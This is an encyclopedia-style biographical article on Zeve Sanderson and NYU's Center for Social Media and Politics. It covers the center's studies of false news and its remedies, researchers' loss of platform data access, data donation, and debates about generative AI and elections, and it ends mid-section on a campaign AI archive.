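# Zeve Sanderson, founding executive director of NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics

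## Education, the NYU lab and the founding of the center, 2012 to 2024

Zeve Sanderson studies how political information, true and false, spreads through social media, search engines and AI tools, and how it affects the people who see it. He was the founding executive director of New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), which opened in October 2019. Between then and September 2025, when he indicated that he was leaving NYU, he co-wrote studies of false news and argued in the press and before regulators that independent researchers need data from online platforms.

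Sanderson's work matters to the debate about AI and elections largely because it predates the debate. He and his colleagues had spent several years measuring who sees false news, who believes it and whether the usual remedies work before generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) came into wide use. Many people then expected a flood of fabricated political content. Sanderson and his colleagues used their measurements to argue that some of the fear about AI was overblown and that other effects deserved more attention.

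Misinformation, the central term in this research, means false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it intends to deceive, so it includes a bogus cure forwarded in good faith. Researchers usually keep the word disinformation for deliberate deceit, such as a government's network of fake accounts. The use of "fake news" is less consistent. In CSMaP's research it has meant articles that professional fact-checkers judged false or misleading, but politicians use it too. In The Brown Daily Herald's *From emotional messages to accusations* (2020), Sanderson pointed out that President Trump's administration often used the phrase to undermine critical reporting. He added that people consume and share fake news fairly rarely, and that he was more concerned about the general decline of trust in media and institutions.

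### Education and the years before 2019

The Brown Daily Herald, Brown University's student newspaper, identified Sanderson as a graduate of the class of 2015. In a short biography published in December 2022, the WashingTech Podcast (2022) described him as "finishing his dissertation" at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. No reliable public source confirms that the university awarded him the doctorate. A later biography, NewsGuard's *Zeve Sanderson*, does not mention one, but it leaves out his education altogether.

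The public record also doesn't show what he did between 2015 and 2019, or when and how he joined the NYU lab from which the center grew. The first firm date is October 2019, when Washington Square News, NYU's student newspaper, quoted him as executive director of the new center. The earliest entry on the center's page of his work, *Zeve Sanderson*, is an April 2020 analysis of how hard it is for ordinary people to identify fake news. He may have worked in the lab before the center opened or joined when it opened.

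### The lab, from 2012

Four NYU professors set up the Social Media and Political Participation (SMaPP) lab in 2012. Joshua Tucker and Jonathan Nagler came from political science, John Jost from psychology, and Richard Bonneau from biology and computer science. The National Science Foundation gave them $1 million over three years, as NYU announced in *New project to examine social media's impact on political attitudes and behavior* (2013).

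Protest was the lab's first big subject. Commentators were crediting Twitter and Facebook with uprisings around the world, mostly based on anecdotes. Tucker thought that "we know little about whether social media actually facilitates political activity". On May 1, 2012, a day of Occupy Wall Street demonstrations in New York, the team collected more than 80,000 tweets with the movement's hashtag or related ones.

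Such data appealed to researchers partly because of its size. Behavioral scientists had relied for decades on surveys of hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, whereas a platform could supply records of tens of millions. Because people post repeatedly, researchers could also follow changes in what a person wrote without relying on that person's memory. Bonneau proposed adapting machine-learning models of the kind used in genomics to find patterns in these records.

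Researchers can't tell from a tweet about a march whether its writer took part, and data drawn only from posts leaves out people who never tweet. The founders planned from the start to use surveys alongside public posts, and combining the two was still a specialty of the center more than a decade later.

After the 2016 presidential election, the lab shifted its focus toward falsehood and manipulation. NYU highlighted four of the lab's findings in *NYU Launches Center for Social Media and Politics* (2019), none of them about protest. The lab found that only a small percentage of Americans had shared links to fake news sites on Facebook during the 2016 campaign, and that people over 65 were disproportionately likely to do so. It also found that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization of paid online trolls, had used local news more than fake news in its effort to disrupt the election.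 In Russian political discussion on Twitter, the lab found characteristics that identify bots. Its fourth finding was that the overall amount of hate speech on Twitter stayed relatively stable from about the start of the 2016 campaign through Trump's first year in office.

Several of these results were less alarming than the public conversation at the time, or alarming in a different way. In the lab's work on age, older Facebook users were less inclined than younger ones to believe fake news but more likely to share it. Sanderson later said this suggested "quite a big difference in believing something and sharing something". The number of shares therefore doesn't measure how many people were misled.

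### The launch of CSMaP

NYU announced the new center on October 10, 2019. The John S. and James L. Knight Foundation and the Charles Koch Foundation each gave $5 million. Siegel Family Endowment, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Hewlett Foundation also contributed. Washington Square News put the total at about $12 million, and Sanderson told the paper that the money would support the center for six years.

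The grants paid for about a dozen additional positions in management, support and research. Tucker, Nagler and Bonneau became co-directors, but Jost, the lab's fourth founder, did not. Knight's grant was part of a $50 million program to build a research field around technology and democracy.

The directors wanted to use the money to do new kinds of research. Tucker hoped to follow behavior across several platforms at once and to run more experiments alongside the lab's observational studies. Observational data can show that people who see more false stories hold different opinions, but those people may have differed before they saw the stories. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign who sees a story, which lets them separate its effect from existing differences between people.

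Nagler worried instead that platforms kept changing the algorithms that determine what users see, so a finding about Facebook's feed one year might not hold the next. He wanted to study things that depended less on any one platform, such as the conditions under which people recognize a fake story. Much of the research Sanderson later co-wrote is of this kind.

Data from social media sites was already hard to acquire. A student researcher in the lab told the newspaper that this had been true ever since the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica improperly used the personal data of millions of Facebook users to target political advertisements. Sanderson spent much of the next five years lobbying on access to data.

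### Criticism of the money

The World Socialist Web Site, which promotes the Socialist Equality Party, attacked the center in September 2020 in *NYU's Center for Social Media & Politics*, calling it a think tank for a frightened ruling class. Its writers quoted a 1974 speech in which Charles Koch urged businessmen to develop talent for the research and writing behind "the popularizing of capitalist ideas", and called the grant to NYU an example of that strategy. They also argued that the lab's studies of demonstrators could help governments watch and suppress protest, and that the center grew out of a wider campaign for internet censorship.

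The censorship charge is the weakest of these. Most of the evidence for it comes from reports that urged platforms to remove false content, but a separate body, the Center for Business and Human Rights at NYU's business school, wrote them. The article also doesn't identify any CSMaP study whose design or conclusions a donor altered. Koch's speech is evidence of his aims in 1974, not of what happened at NYU.

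The point about protest is stronger. One of the studies the article cites used machine learning to infer from tweets what motivated potential Occupy Wall Street demonstrators, and recommended social media as a real-time source on such motives. A police department could use the same technique. Publishing the method carries that risk whoever pays for the work, so removing Koch's money would not eliminate it.

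The center does not appear to have responded publicly to the article. The Charles Koch Foundation's *New York University Launches New Center to Study How Information Flows Online* (2019) linked to the grant agreement, so outsiders could check the terms of the foundation's funding.

### What the executive director did

The faculty directors of a research center at an American university usually set its scientific direction while holding professorships and teaching. An executive director more often runs the center day to day, including its budgets and staff. CSMaP seems to have divided the work roughly this way, though its publications reveal only a little about Sanderson's administrative duties.

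Tucker's other commitments help explain why such a center needs someone in the second role. According to Tech Policy Press' *Joshua Tucker*, he is a professor of politics with affiliations in Russian and Slavic studies and in data science. He also directs NYU's Jordan Center for the Advanced Study of Russia and co-chaired the outside academic team that studied Facebook and the 2020 US election. In the 2023–24 academic year, he and Nagler taught undergraduate and graduate courses and mentored more than two dozen students.

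Sanderson explained the budget to the student newspaper in 2019. He signed the introduction to the center's *Annual Report 2023–2024* with the two professors. In February 2024, he presented a policy paper at a conference in Washington on how users might share their own platform data with researchers.

He was also a working researcher. The center's page of his work lists 30 items from April 2020 to March 2025. Seven are journal articles, two are working papers, and the other 21 are data analyses, opinion pieces and policy submissions for the public and officials. Nine of the 30 are labeled "policy," the earliest being the center's May 2023 comments to the European Commission on researchers' access to data. Many of the pieces had several authors, and the list does not show who contributed what.

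Sanderson's share of the center's output was large in 2023–24. His page lists four of the nine peer-reviewed publications that CSMaP counted for the year and three of its five articles in the popular press.

### The center in 2023 and 2024

By the fall of 2024 CSMaP had 18 full-time researchers and operations staff, along with affiliated faculty, graduate students and research assistants. It had posted seven working papers in addition to the nine peer-reviewed publications, and it had 45 research projects under way. Several of the new projects dealt with generative AI. One was an archive of how political campaigns use AI, and others tested labels on AI-generated images and the use of chatbots to check political news.

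The center had meanwhile rebuilt its methods around people who agree to share their data, because most large platforms had restricted or ended researchers' access. It surveyed a panel of about 4,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov and collected Twitter, Facebook and YouTube data from respondents. It also asked respondents to install a browser extension that recorded their web browsing, and it built an Android app that recorded what users saw on social media. The researchers could then compare each person's beliefs with what that person had seen online. However, people willing to install such software may differ from those who refuse, and a larger panel does not by itself remove that bias.

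In 2024, Koch and Knight were still among the funders, and the center also thanked Google. It did not publish the size or purpose of Google's gift in the report. The gift is a more direct conflict of interest than anything in the Koch grant, since Google owns YouTube and the dominant search engine, both of which CSMaP studies. The center also presented its research to Google, YouTube and OpenAI that year. Still, the first study among the year's highlights found that searching online to check a false story can make people more likely to believe it, and the center called on search companies to invest in solutions. This is some evidence that Google's support did not buy silence about search, but one unwelcome finding cannot rule out subtler influence, for example on which projects get started.

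Bonneau was no longer a co-director by this time. The World Socialist Web Site still named him as one in September 2020, but the 2023–24 report and the center's *About* page list only Nagler and Tucker as faculty directors. NYU's public material does not give a date or reason for his departure.

### Outside roles

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, lists Sanderson as an adviser but gives no dates. It says he also consults for international nongovernmental organizations on "information integrity", a broad term for efforts to keep public information reliable. The advisory role was close to his research, since NewsGuard sells its ratings and so has a stake in how researchers and platforms define unreliable news.

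The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's institute for studying the internet and society, described him as an affiliate in May 2025 but gave no starting date. Its directory of people did not list him in December 2026.

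## Studies of false news and its remedies, 2020 to 2024

Sanderson co-wrote four papers testing common remedies for false news: warning labels, the judgment of ordinary people, online searches, and measures that slow a story's spread. Most of the remedies did less than their supporters hoped. Searching online often made people more likely to believe a false story.

Sanderson is the first author, usually the person who did most of the work, of the paper on labels. He is the second author of the papers on crowds and searching, and the fourth author of the paper on spread. Megan Brown, a researcher at the center, worked with him on the labels paper. His co-authors on the other three were Kevin Aslett, a political scientist later at the University of Central Florida, William Godel, then a doctoral candidate at NYU, and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School. Two of the center's directors, Tucker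 and Nagler, co-wrote all four papers, and Bonneau co-wrote all but the one on searching.

### Warning labels on Trump's tweets

Around the 2020 US election, Twitter put labels on roughly 300,000 tweets that it considered disputed and potentially misleading. It covered another 456 with warnings and prevented users from retweeting, liking or replying to them. *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson, Brown and colleagues, 2021) compares how far Trump's tweets spread under each treatment. The study excludes other politicians because Trump was far more popular and had most of the flagged tweets, so in a mixed sample his popularity could have looked like an effect of the labels.

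The sample was 1,149 tweets about politics, posted between November 1, 2020 and January 8, 2021, when Twitter suspended Trump's account. Twitter had left 830 of them alone, labeled 303 and blocked 16. Blocking stopped tweets from spreading on Twitter itself, and the company usually acted within an hour. Labeled and untouched tweets spread at similar rates for the first two hours. After that, the labeled ones spread for longer and reached further. They also got the most likes.

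The comparison can't show that the labels backfired, because Twitter chose which tweets to label. Suppose a false claim about vote counting drew 80,000 retweets with a label but would have drawn 100,000 without one, while an unlabeled tweet about a rally drew 50,000. The labeled tweet would have spread further than the unlabeled one even though the label reduced its spread. Twitter, unlike outside researchers, could have tested its labels by randomly withholding them from some eligible tweets. The study also didn't measure belief, and labels may have made readers more skeptical of tweets they still shared.

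The researchers then looked for the same messages on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit, where the 16 blocked messages appeared more often than the labeled or untouched ones. On Reddit, the communities where they appeared had more than five times as many subscribers on average. Facebook users engaged with the blocked messages the most, while Instagram users engaged with them the least.

Again, the blocked messages may have been the most inflammatory, and a few extraordinary tweets can skew an average across only 16. The Facebook and Instagram data also came mostly from large public pages. But the paper still shows that a message one company blocks can reach a large audience through others, whatever caused the spread.

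### Crowds against professional fact-checkers

For the other three studies, the team needed newly published false stories. Organizations such as Snopes and PolitiFact may take days or weeks to check a story, if they check it at all, and researchers who pick their own examples can make the test too easy or too hard. The team therefore had an algorithm pick the most popular recent article from each of several groups of news sites. The five groups in the full version were liberal and conservative mainstream sites, and low-quality sites that leaned left, right or neither way. Professional fact-checkers and ordinary Americans then judged each article, usually within three days of publication. The team treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the correct one.

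In *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), Godel, Sanderson and colleagues used this method to test whether crowds could do the fact-checkers' job. Platforms were interested in the idea because a crowd is cheap, quick and harder to accuse of political bias. The team collected 12,883 ratings of 135 articles from the three low-quality groups. They then used these ratings to assemble many artificial crowds of one to 25 people, as CSMaP described in *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*

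Fact-checkers disagree among themselves, so the team set the crowd's target at 72.8 percent rather than 100, the rate at which one fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others. *A Modest Ox* (2021), published in Tech Policy Press, reported that crowds of randomly chosen people stayed below 63 percent when their most common answer was taken as the verdict. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64 percent. The best machine-learning models, which used the crowd's answers as inputs, reached 68 percent on a set of articles where the fact-checkers' benchmark was 69.4 percent.

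CSMaP announced that ordinary users "cannot effectively identify" false news in real time. That claim fits the simple votes better than the best models, which came within 1.4 points of a professional fact-checker. But this benchmark was probably too low, because the fact-checkers did only internet research and would likely have agreed more often if they had also called sources, as they usually do.

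A few weeks earlier, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had published a more hopeful result in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. They asked 1,128 Americans to rate 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking, and found that small, politically balanced groups agreed well with fact-checkers.

Sanderson's team pointed to differences in the tasks. Many of the Facebook articles were months or years old, some came from mainstream outlets, and the raters saw only the headline and first sentence. Godel's raters read whole articles, a few days old at most, from sites known to publish falsehoods. Their task was probably harder, and it is closer to what a platform faces when a new story is spreading.

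### Searching online to check a story

Media-literacy guides often tell readers to search for other coverage of a suspicious story. *Do Your Own Research*, an early draft of a paper by Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, cited such advice from Facebook and the US surgeon general. The final version, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, reported five experiments on whether the advice works. It appeared online in *Nature* in December 2023 and in print the next month.

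| Experiment | Dates | Design | People rating false stories | False stories | Increase in "true" ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nov. 2019–Jan. 2020 | Two random groups | 1,748 | 13 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | Nov. 2019–Feb. 2020 | Same people before and after searching | 1,010 | 33 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | Mar.–Apr. 2020 | As in 2, with the same stories months later | 982 | 33 | 6.6 points |
| 4 | May–June 2020 | As in 2, with COVID-19 stories | 386 | 13 | 6.7 points |
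| 5 | July–Nov. 2021 | Two random groups, with Google results recorded | 1,072 | 17 | 10.7 points |

In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged one group, but not the other, to search before judging a story. The second was a harder test because people had already judged the story and would have to change their answer. After searching, 17.6 percent of those who had correctly called a story false switched to "true", while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false".

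The third experiment found that the problem did not fade once fact-checks and better reporting had time to appear. The fourth tested whether searching works better on a subject that reliable outlets cover heavily, and the effect was again about the same size.

The center summarized the result as an increase in belief of "approximately 20 percent", a relative change that is easy to misread. In the first experiment, the share of ratings that were "true" rose by 5.7 percentage points, or 19 percent, which implies that it was about 30 percent in the group without the prompt. Out of 1,000 ratings of false stories, about 300 would be "true" without the prompt and 357 with it. Most people who searched still did not call the false story true.

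In the fifth experiment, the researchers looked for an explanation by having participants install a browser extension that recorded the top ten Google results for those who searched. They graded the news sites in these results with scores from NewsGuard, the ratings company that lists Sanderson as an adviser. Searches about false stories returned at least one unreliable site for 38 percent of people, compared with 15 percent for true stories. Belief in false stories rose among people for whom at least a tenth of the results were unreliable, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites.

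The wording of a search made a large difference. About 9 percent of queries were just the article's headline or web address. Of such queries about false stories, 77 percent returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other queries. Part of that gap came from Google returning the original article, but when the researchers excluded it, the figures were still 57 and 18 percent.

One false story claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". None of the queries that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63 percent of those with "engineered famine" did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so searches for it mostly returned other sites repeating the claim. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste the story's headline or web address into their searches.

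This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers did not randomly assign good or bad search results, and people who got bad ones may have differed in other ways. The fifth experiment also lost 62 percent of the search group, compared with 20 percent of the other group, though those who remained looked similar on the traits the team measured.

The instructions could also have pushed people toward bad evidence. The team told people who found no trusted source to use the most relevant evidence from any source, "even one you don't trust". But the team found similar effects in a sixth experiment with different instructions, which makes this explanation less likely.

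A bigger limitation is how the team determined which stories were false. It relied on fact-checkers, whose agreement scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The search effect was weaker for stories they more clearly agreed were false. When the team kept only stories whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect on "true" ratings was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Searching may therefore mislead people mostly about ambiguous stories, such as those that exaggerate a real event, and less about complete fabrications.

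Searching also raised belief in true stories, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. The gains were larger for true stories from low-quality sites than for true mainstream stories, which many people already believed. So whether advising people to search does harm overall depends on what they check. By the first experiment's numbers, someone who checks ten true stories for every false one would judge more stories correctly after searching, but someone who checks only dubious stories could do worse. Aslett and colleagues thought designers of media-literacy programs should give heavy weight to the added belief in false news, and suggested teaching better search techniques.

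Other research has found searching helpful. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people gave misleading videos a lower credibility score after an internet search, an average of 1.9 instead of 2.2. That study was much smaller and used videos instead of popular news articles, so it doesn't overturn the *Nature* result, but it is a reason not to extend it to every kind of falsehood.

The experiments also ended a year before the release of ChatGPT. Participants chose among links, whereas a chatbot or AI search tool reads pages for the user and composes an answer. Such a tool might discard an unreliable page or repeat its claim more convincingly, and the 2021 data don't show which happens more often.

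### Who sees a false story and believes it

In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) tried to count only "receptive" users, meaning those who probably saw a story and would probably believe it. Counts of views and shares don't account for differences in how likely readers are to believe a story.

The team used 139 popular articles from late 2019 and early 2020, of which fact-checkers had rated 102 true and 37 false or misleading. About 90 Americans judged each article within 48 hours of publication, which showed how belief varied with political ideology. Separately, the team collected 139,734 tweets linking to the articles and the follower lists of the people who posted them, and estimated users' ideology from the accounts they followed. For each article $j$, the number of receptive users was

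$$r_j = \sum_i x_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the number of exposed users in ideological group $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the share of survey respondents in that group who believed the article. If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives saw a story that 40 percent of liberals and 10 percent of conservatives believed, the estimate would be 40 plus 10, or 50 receptive users.

The false articles produced about 16.5 million potential exposures, 5.8 million of them among receptive users. The true articles produced 492 million, 375 million of them among receptive users. Potential exposure among receptive users was therefore about 65 times as large for true news, partly because the sample held more true articles. Per article, it was about 23 times as large. People who saw the false stories were politically diverse, but those likely to believe them were concentrated at the ideological extremes.

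Receptive users also tended to see false stories early. The average false article reached half of its receptive audience within three hours, and 61 percent within six. The team simulated what Twitter could have done about it:

| Measure | Assumed effect on each user or tweet | Largest average cut in receptive exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Extra steps before sharing | 75% fewer retweets | 16.5% |
| Fact-check label | 25% fewer retweets, 17% less belief | 22.4% |
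| Light downranking | Tweets 25% less likely to appear in feeds | 21.7% |
| Heavy downranking | Tweets 75% less likely to appear in feeds | 68.2% |

Measures against resharing did little because accounts with many followers often posted the story first, and their followers saw it without any retweet. The results also assume the best case, in which Twitter acts the moment a story appears. With a delay of more than ten hours, even heavy downranking cut exposure among receptive users by 25 percent or less. In CSMaP's *Online misinformation most likely to be believed by ideological extremists*, Sanderson called existing measures "typically too slow to prevent exposure among those most receptive to it".

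The totals are rough. Twitter didn't reveal who saw a tweet, so the team assumed that every follower did, which gives an upper limit. They also assumed that followers typically saw each tweet within a few hours, and they predicted belief from ideology alone. The percentages for downranking depend largely on the assumed 25 and 75 percent, which no published study supported. The conclusion about delay is more reliable because it depends mainly on the recorded times of real tweets. It applies to popular stories on the Twitter of 2019 and 2020, when people's feeds came mostly from accounts they followed.

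### Crowd-written notes since 2025

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes worldwide in December 2022. Volunteers write short corrections to posts, and X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking on its platforms. It cited bias, a charge that fact-checkers dispute (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025, *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*). Meta began testing its own version of the notes that year.

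Unlike the crowds that Godel and colleagues tested, Community Notes contributors choose what to check, and they explain their reasoning and cite sources instead of just voting true or false. The results have been better than the 2021 study might have suggested. According to *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026), field studies show that a displayed note substantially reduces later reposting, on both sides of the political spectrum. Notes also lead some authors to delete false posts. But *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that notes may arrive too late to make a decisive difference, the same problem that Tokita and colleagues had identified.

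*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites research in which only about 11.5 percent of proposed notes reached the agreement needed for publication, and a tenth of the contributors wrote about 58 percent of the notes. Raters' reluctance to put in effort is another threat to the program, according to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026). The corrections also don't seem to change the behavior of the people who receive them, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

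Community Notes also depends on professional fact-checkers, whose workload it was supposed to ease, because contributors often cite their work. Augenstein and colleagues concluded that community efforts cannot replace professional fact-checkers, much as Sanderson's team had in 2021. If platforms stop paying for professional checks, volunteers may have less to cite.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, an AI-assisted form of Community Notes. Faster notes could reach more of a false story's early audience. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes two other weaknesses of the program that speed alone won't fix: biased raters can manipulate the system, and notes tend to appear on topics that are easier to check.

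## Data access, generative AI and elections, 2022 to 2025

Tokita and colleagues could estimate who saw and believed false stories only because they had Twitter data in bulk. By the summer of 2023, few academics could afford to collect that much data.

### What researchers lost

Twitter had been the most open of the large platforms. Most posts were public, and academics could request about 10 million tweets a month for free through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software retrieve data from a company's servers. In February 2023, about three months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that free access would end. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024), which Sanderson co-wrote, listed the new monthly prices: $100 for 10,000 tweets, $5,000 for a million and $42,000 for 50 million. Anyone who wanted roughly the old allowance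 had to pay the top rate, about $500,000 a year. The Japan Times (2023) reported that by November researchers had canceled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform.

In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on its platforms, less than three months before the US election. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics had joined more than 50 organizations and individuals in asking Meta to keep it running.

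In November 2022, days after Musk laid off half of Twitter's staff, The Hill published *Musk’s Twitter Shake-Up Could Deliver a Critical Blow to Social Media Research*. In it, Sanderson pointed out that no law required platforms to share data, so researchers depended on whoever owned the company.

Twitter's openness had already skewed research toward it. Communications journals had published more studies of Twitter than of YouTube, although YouTube was the most popular social platform among American adults. Researchers therefore lost access to the platform they knew best, while the others stayed mostly closed.

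### Access by law

In the same op-ed, Sanderson backed two bills in Congress. One, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would let researchers submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, which could compel platforms to hand over data. The other would have created an office for independent research within a new bureau of the Federal Trade Commission. As of December 2024, researchers in the US still had no legal right to platform data. CSMaP filed a brief in two Supreme Court cases on the Florida and Texas social media laws, asking the justices to leave room for transparency rules.

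The European Union has such a law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must let researchers study publicly accessible data. To get private data, researchers must show a national regulator that they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and need it to study "systemic risks" in the EU.

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) commented on the EU's Digital Services Act in May 2023 and again in December 2024, when the European Commission was drafting detailed rules on access to private data. In the 2024 comment, *Feedback on the EU's Digital Services Act*, Sanderson and five colleagues asked for proper inventories of the data each platform holds. Without them, researchers have to guess, for example, whether a platform keeps deleted posts. They also wanted regulators to have up to 60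 working days for unusually complex requests, instead of 21, because they feared rushed reviews would produce more rejections. The Commission adopted its rules on July 2, 2025, according to CELE's *Data Access for Researchers*.

An inventory will not expand the law's limited scope. The law covers only risks in the EU and only the largest services, which in 2024 did not include Telegram. In late 2023, no generative AI company was large enough to fall under its data-sharing rules.

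### How data donation works

Data donation is a way around some of these limits. European privacy law entitles people to a machine-readable copy of their personal data from an online service, and they can pass that copy to a researcher. In Sanderson and Mohammed (2024), in *A Multi-Stakeholder Approach for Leveraging Data Portability to Support Research*, the example is a study of which political videos TikTok shows to different groups. Lama Mohammed was a policy fellow at the center. On TikTok's phone app at the time, the process went like this:

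1. The researchers explain the study, and a participant agrees to take part.
2. The participant clicks through five screens of settings to request the file.
3. TikTok prepares the file, which can take several days, and may not send a notification when it is ready.
4. The participant has four days to download the file before the link expires.
5. The participant finds the file in the phone's storage and sends it to the researchers.
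6. The researchers clean the records, some of which may be missing or poorly documented, and match them to the participant's survey answers.

Like the center's survey panel, the finished dataset links what people saw to what they believe. It can also combine several platforms.

Some people drop out before completing a data donation, and those who finish probably have better technical skills and faster connections. Other differences are harder to see. Suppose a tenth of TikTok users watch a lot of political video and are twice as likely as everyone else to complete a donation. They would make up about 18 percent of the dataset, and adjusting for age or sex might not correct that overrepresentation. Sanderson and Mohammed proposed that platforms send the file straight to researchers once a participant consents. That would reduce dropout after consent, but not the number of people who refuse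 at the start.

The other problem is privacy. The file from the phone app included direct messages, which donors could not leave out, so they also shared messages from friends who didn't know about the study. TikTok's website let users choose which data to download. Sanderson and Mohammed acknowledged the problem but noted that donors have at least consented, while people whose data is collected through an API often have not.

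Sanderson had proposed the same method for chatbots in November 2023, in the Tech Policy Press article *Beyond Red Teaming*. Red teaming means trying to make an AI system misbehave in order to find and fix its faults. It shows how badly a system can behave, but not what millions of people ordinarily ask it. The article urged companies such as OpenAI to make data donation easy, partly in their own interest, because the public will hear mostly about failures if those are all outsiders can study.

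The article also argued that chatbot records don't raise social media's privacy problem, because there is no feed of other people's posts and OpenAI's terms gave users ownership of what they typed and what they got back. But people paste in colleagues' emails and describe relatives' illnesses, and owning the text of a conversation does not mean those people have consented to sharing it. The records also contain the donor's own secrets. Data Transfer Initiative's *Data portability and researcher access* (2026) observes that many people now take their symptoms to a chatbot before a search engine. Removing names would help, but a distinctive story can still identify someone.

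Access to chatbot records soon became a separate policy question. Nicholas (2024) thanked Sanderson for his comments on *Grounding AI Policy*, a report on the subject from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit in Washington.

### TikTok and web scraping

In early 2025, a US law required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it shut down. Sanderson, Solomon Messing and Scott Babwah Brennen argued in *Mosaics of Insight* (2025) that a sale would not end the risk of foreign influence. Messing, a researcher at the center, had worked at Facebook and Twitter, and Brennen directed NYU's Center on Technology Policy. The three wrote that a foreign account on Facebook needs followers before it can reach many people. TikTok recommends videos from strangers, based partly on other users' reactions, so a network of coordinated accounts might push a video into people's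 feeds.

TikTok had responded to such worries by letting the software company Oracle inspect its code. The three researchers thought this could not resolve them, because what a recommendation system shows depends on user data as well as code. They pointed to Twitter, which published its recommendation code in 2023 around the time it cut off researchers' access to data. Outsiders ended up knowing less about the platform, including about foreign campaigns on it.

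The comparison is persuasive, though it may be a little unfair to code audits, since an auditor inside a company could examine more than Twitter made public. Data on feeds is also limited, because it could show that TikTok favored videos friendly to Beijing, but not whether an official had demanded it or users liked them. Sanderson and his colleagues accepted that no single source of data would be enough. They wanted TikTok to improve its researcher API, allow experiments on the platform and promise not to sue academics who scrape it.

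Scraping means using software to collect what a website or app displays. It doesn't require a platform's permission, so it was the obvious fallback once the APIs closed. Brown and colleagues wrote their guide for American academics planning to scrape. They judged the legal risk lowest for pages anyone can see without logging in. The risk rises when a scraper gets past a technical barrier or continues after the company has sent a letter telling it to stop. Most large platforms ban scraping in their terms of service, but courts have sometimes declined to enforce these bans. In one case, a judge found that a nonprofit's scraping of public posts had not harmed X.

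Universities often leave researchers to work out alone whether scraping is legal. Ethics boards generally don't consider the question, and a university's lawyers represent the university, not the researcher. The guide therefore suggests that people planning risky projects consider hiring their own lawyer. It also recommends collecting data slowly enough not to overload a site.

### Warnings about AI before the 2024 election

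Sanderson was more worried about AI and elections in his early writing than his later reputation suggests. In July 2023 he, Tucker, Nagler and Messing answered a White House request for ideas on the risks of AI. They argued in the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *White House OSTP Comments on AI* (2023) that social media had made falsehoods easy to spread and that AI was now making them easy to produce. They imagined a fake picture of shredded ballots circulating on Election Day and leading to violence.

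Their main proposal was to label AI-generated content when a system produces it, with a watermark or a record of its origin in the file. They hoped to avoid the partisan fight over who decides what is true, because a label would show only how someone made the content. For the same reason, labels would mark accurate AI illustrations but not lies typed by hand. They also recognized that people could run freely available models on their own computers without labeling the output, and suggested that stricter rules might be necessary.

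In January 2024, Sanderson, Messing and Tucker argued in Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* that many fears about AI's effect on elections were overblown, but that AI could still cause new kinds of harm. They based the first claim on research into earlier elections. News made up about 14 percent of the average American's media diet, and most of it came from television. On Twitter in 2016, 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news. Most voters had chosen a party long before Election Day, so one more false story was unlikely to change their minds.

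These are facts about averages, and the essay acknowledges in a footnote that a factor with no effect on most people could still decide a very close race. If a candidate leads by half a percentage point, the result would reverse if about 0.3 percent of voters switched sides.

The essay then described what might be different this time. Cheap production would put more false stories into circulation, each with a small chance of going viral, and better tools could make them more convincing. TikTok could show them to young people with little interest in politics, whose views might be easier to change. Alarm about AI could itself damage trust. In one poll, 53 percent of Americans thought AI misinformation would affect who won the presidency, though nobody yet had evidence that it would.

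That alarm could also increase the "liar's dividend," the benefit public figures gain by dismissing real evidence as fake, which is easier when people know that convincing fakes exist. Defendants in the January 6 cases had already tried to dismiss video evidence this way. In several studies, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found that politicians could gain support by falsely claiming that real scandals were fake. The tactic worked less well against video than against written reports, but that difference may shrink as fake video improves.

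Something similar happened during the campaign, when Donald Trump and others claimed that photographs of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris were fake. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures, so the claim was easy to disprove. It would be much harder to prove that a recording of a private conversation was real.

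### The archive and its 71 examples

In 2024, CSMaP and Brennen's center started the AI Political Archive with the American Association of Political Consultants to find out how campaigns used AI. They hoped consultants would submit their own work, including work from state and local races that national reporters ignored. Few did, perhaps because voters tend to dislike AI in campaigns.

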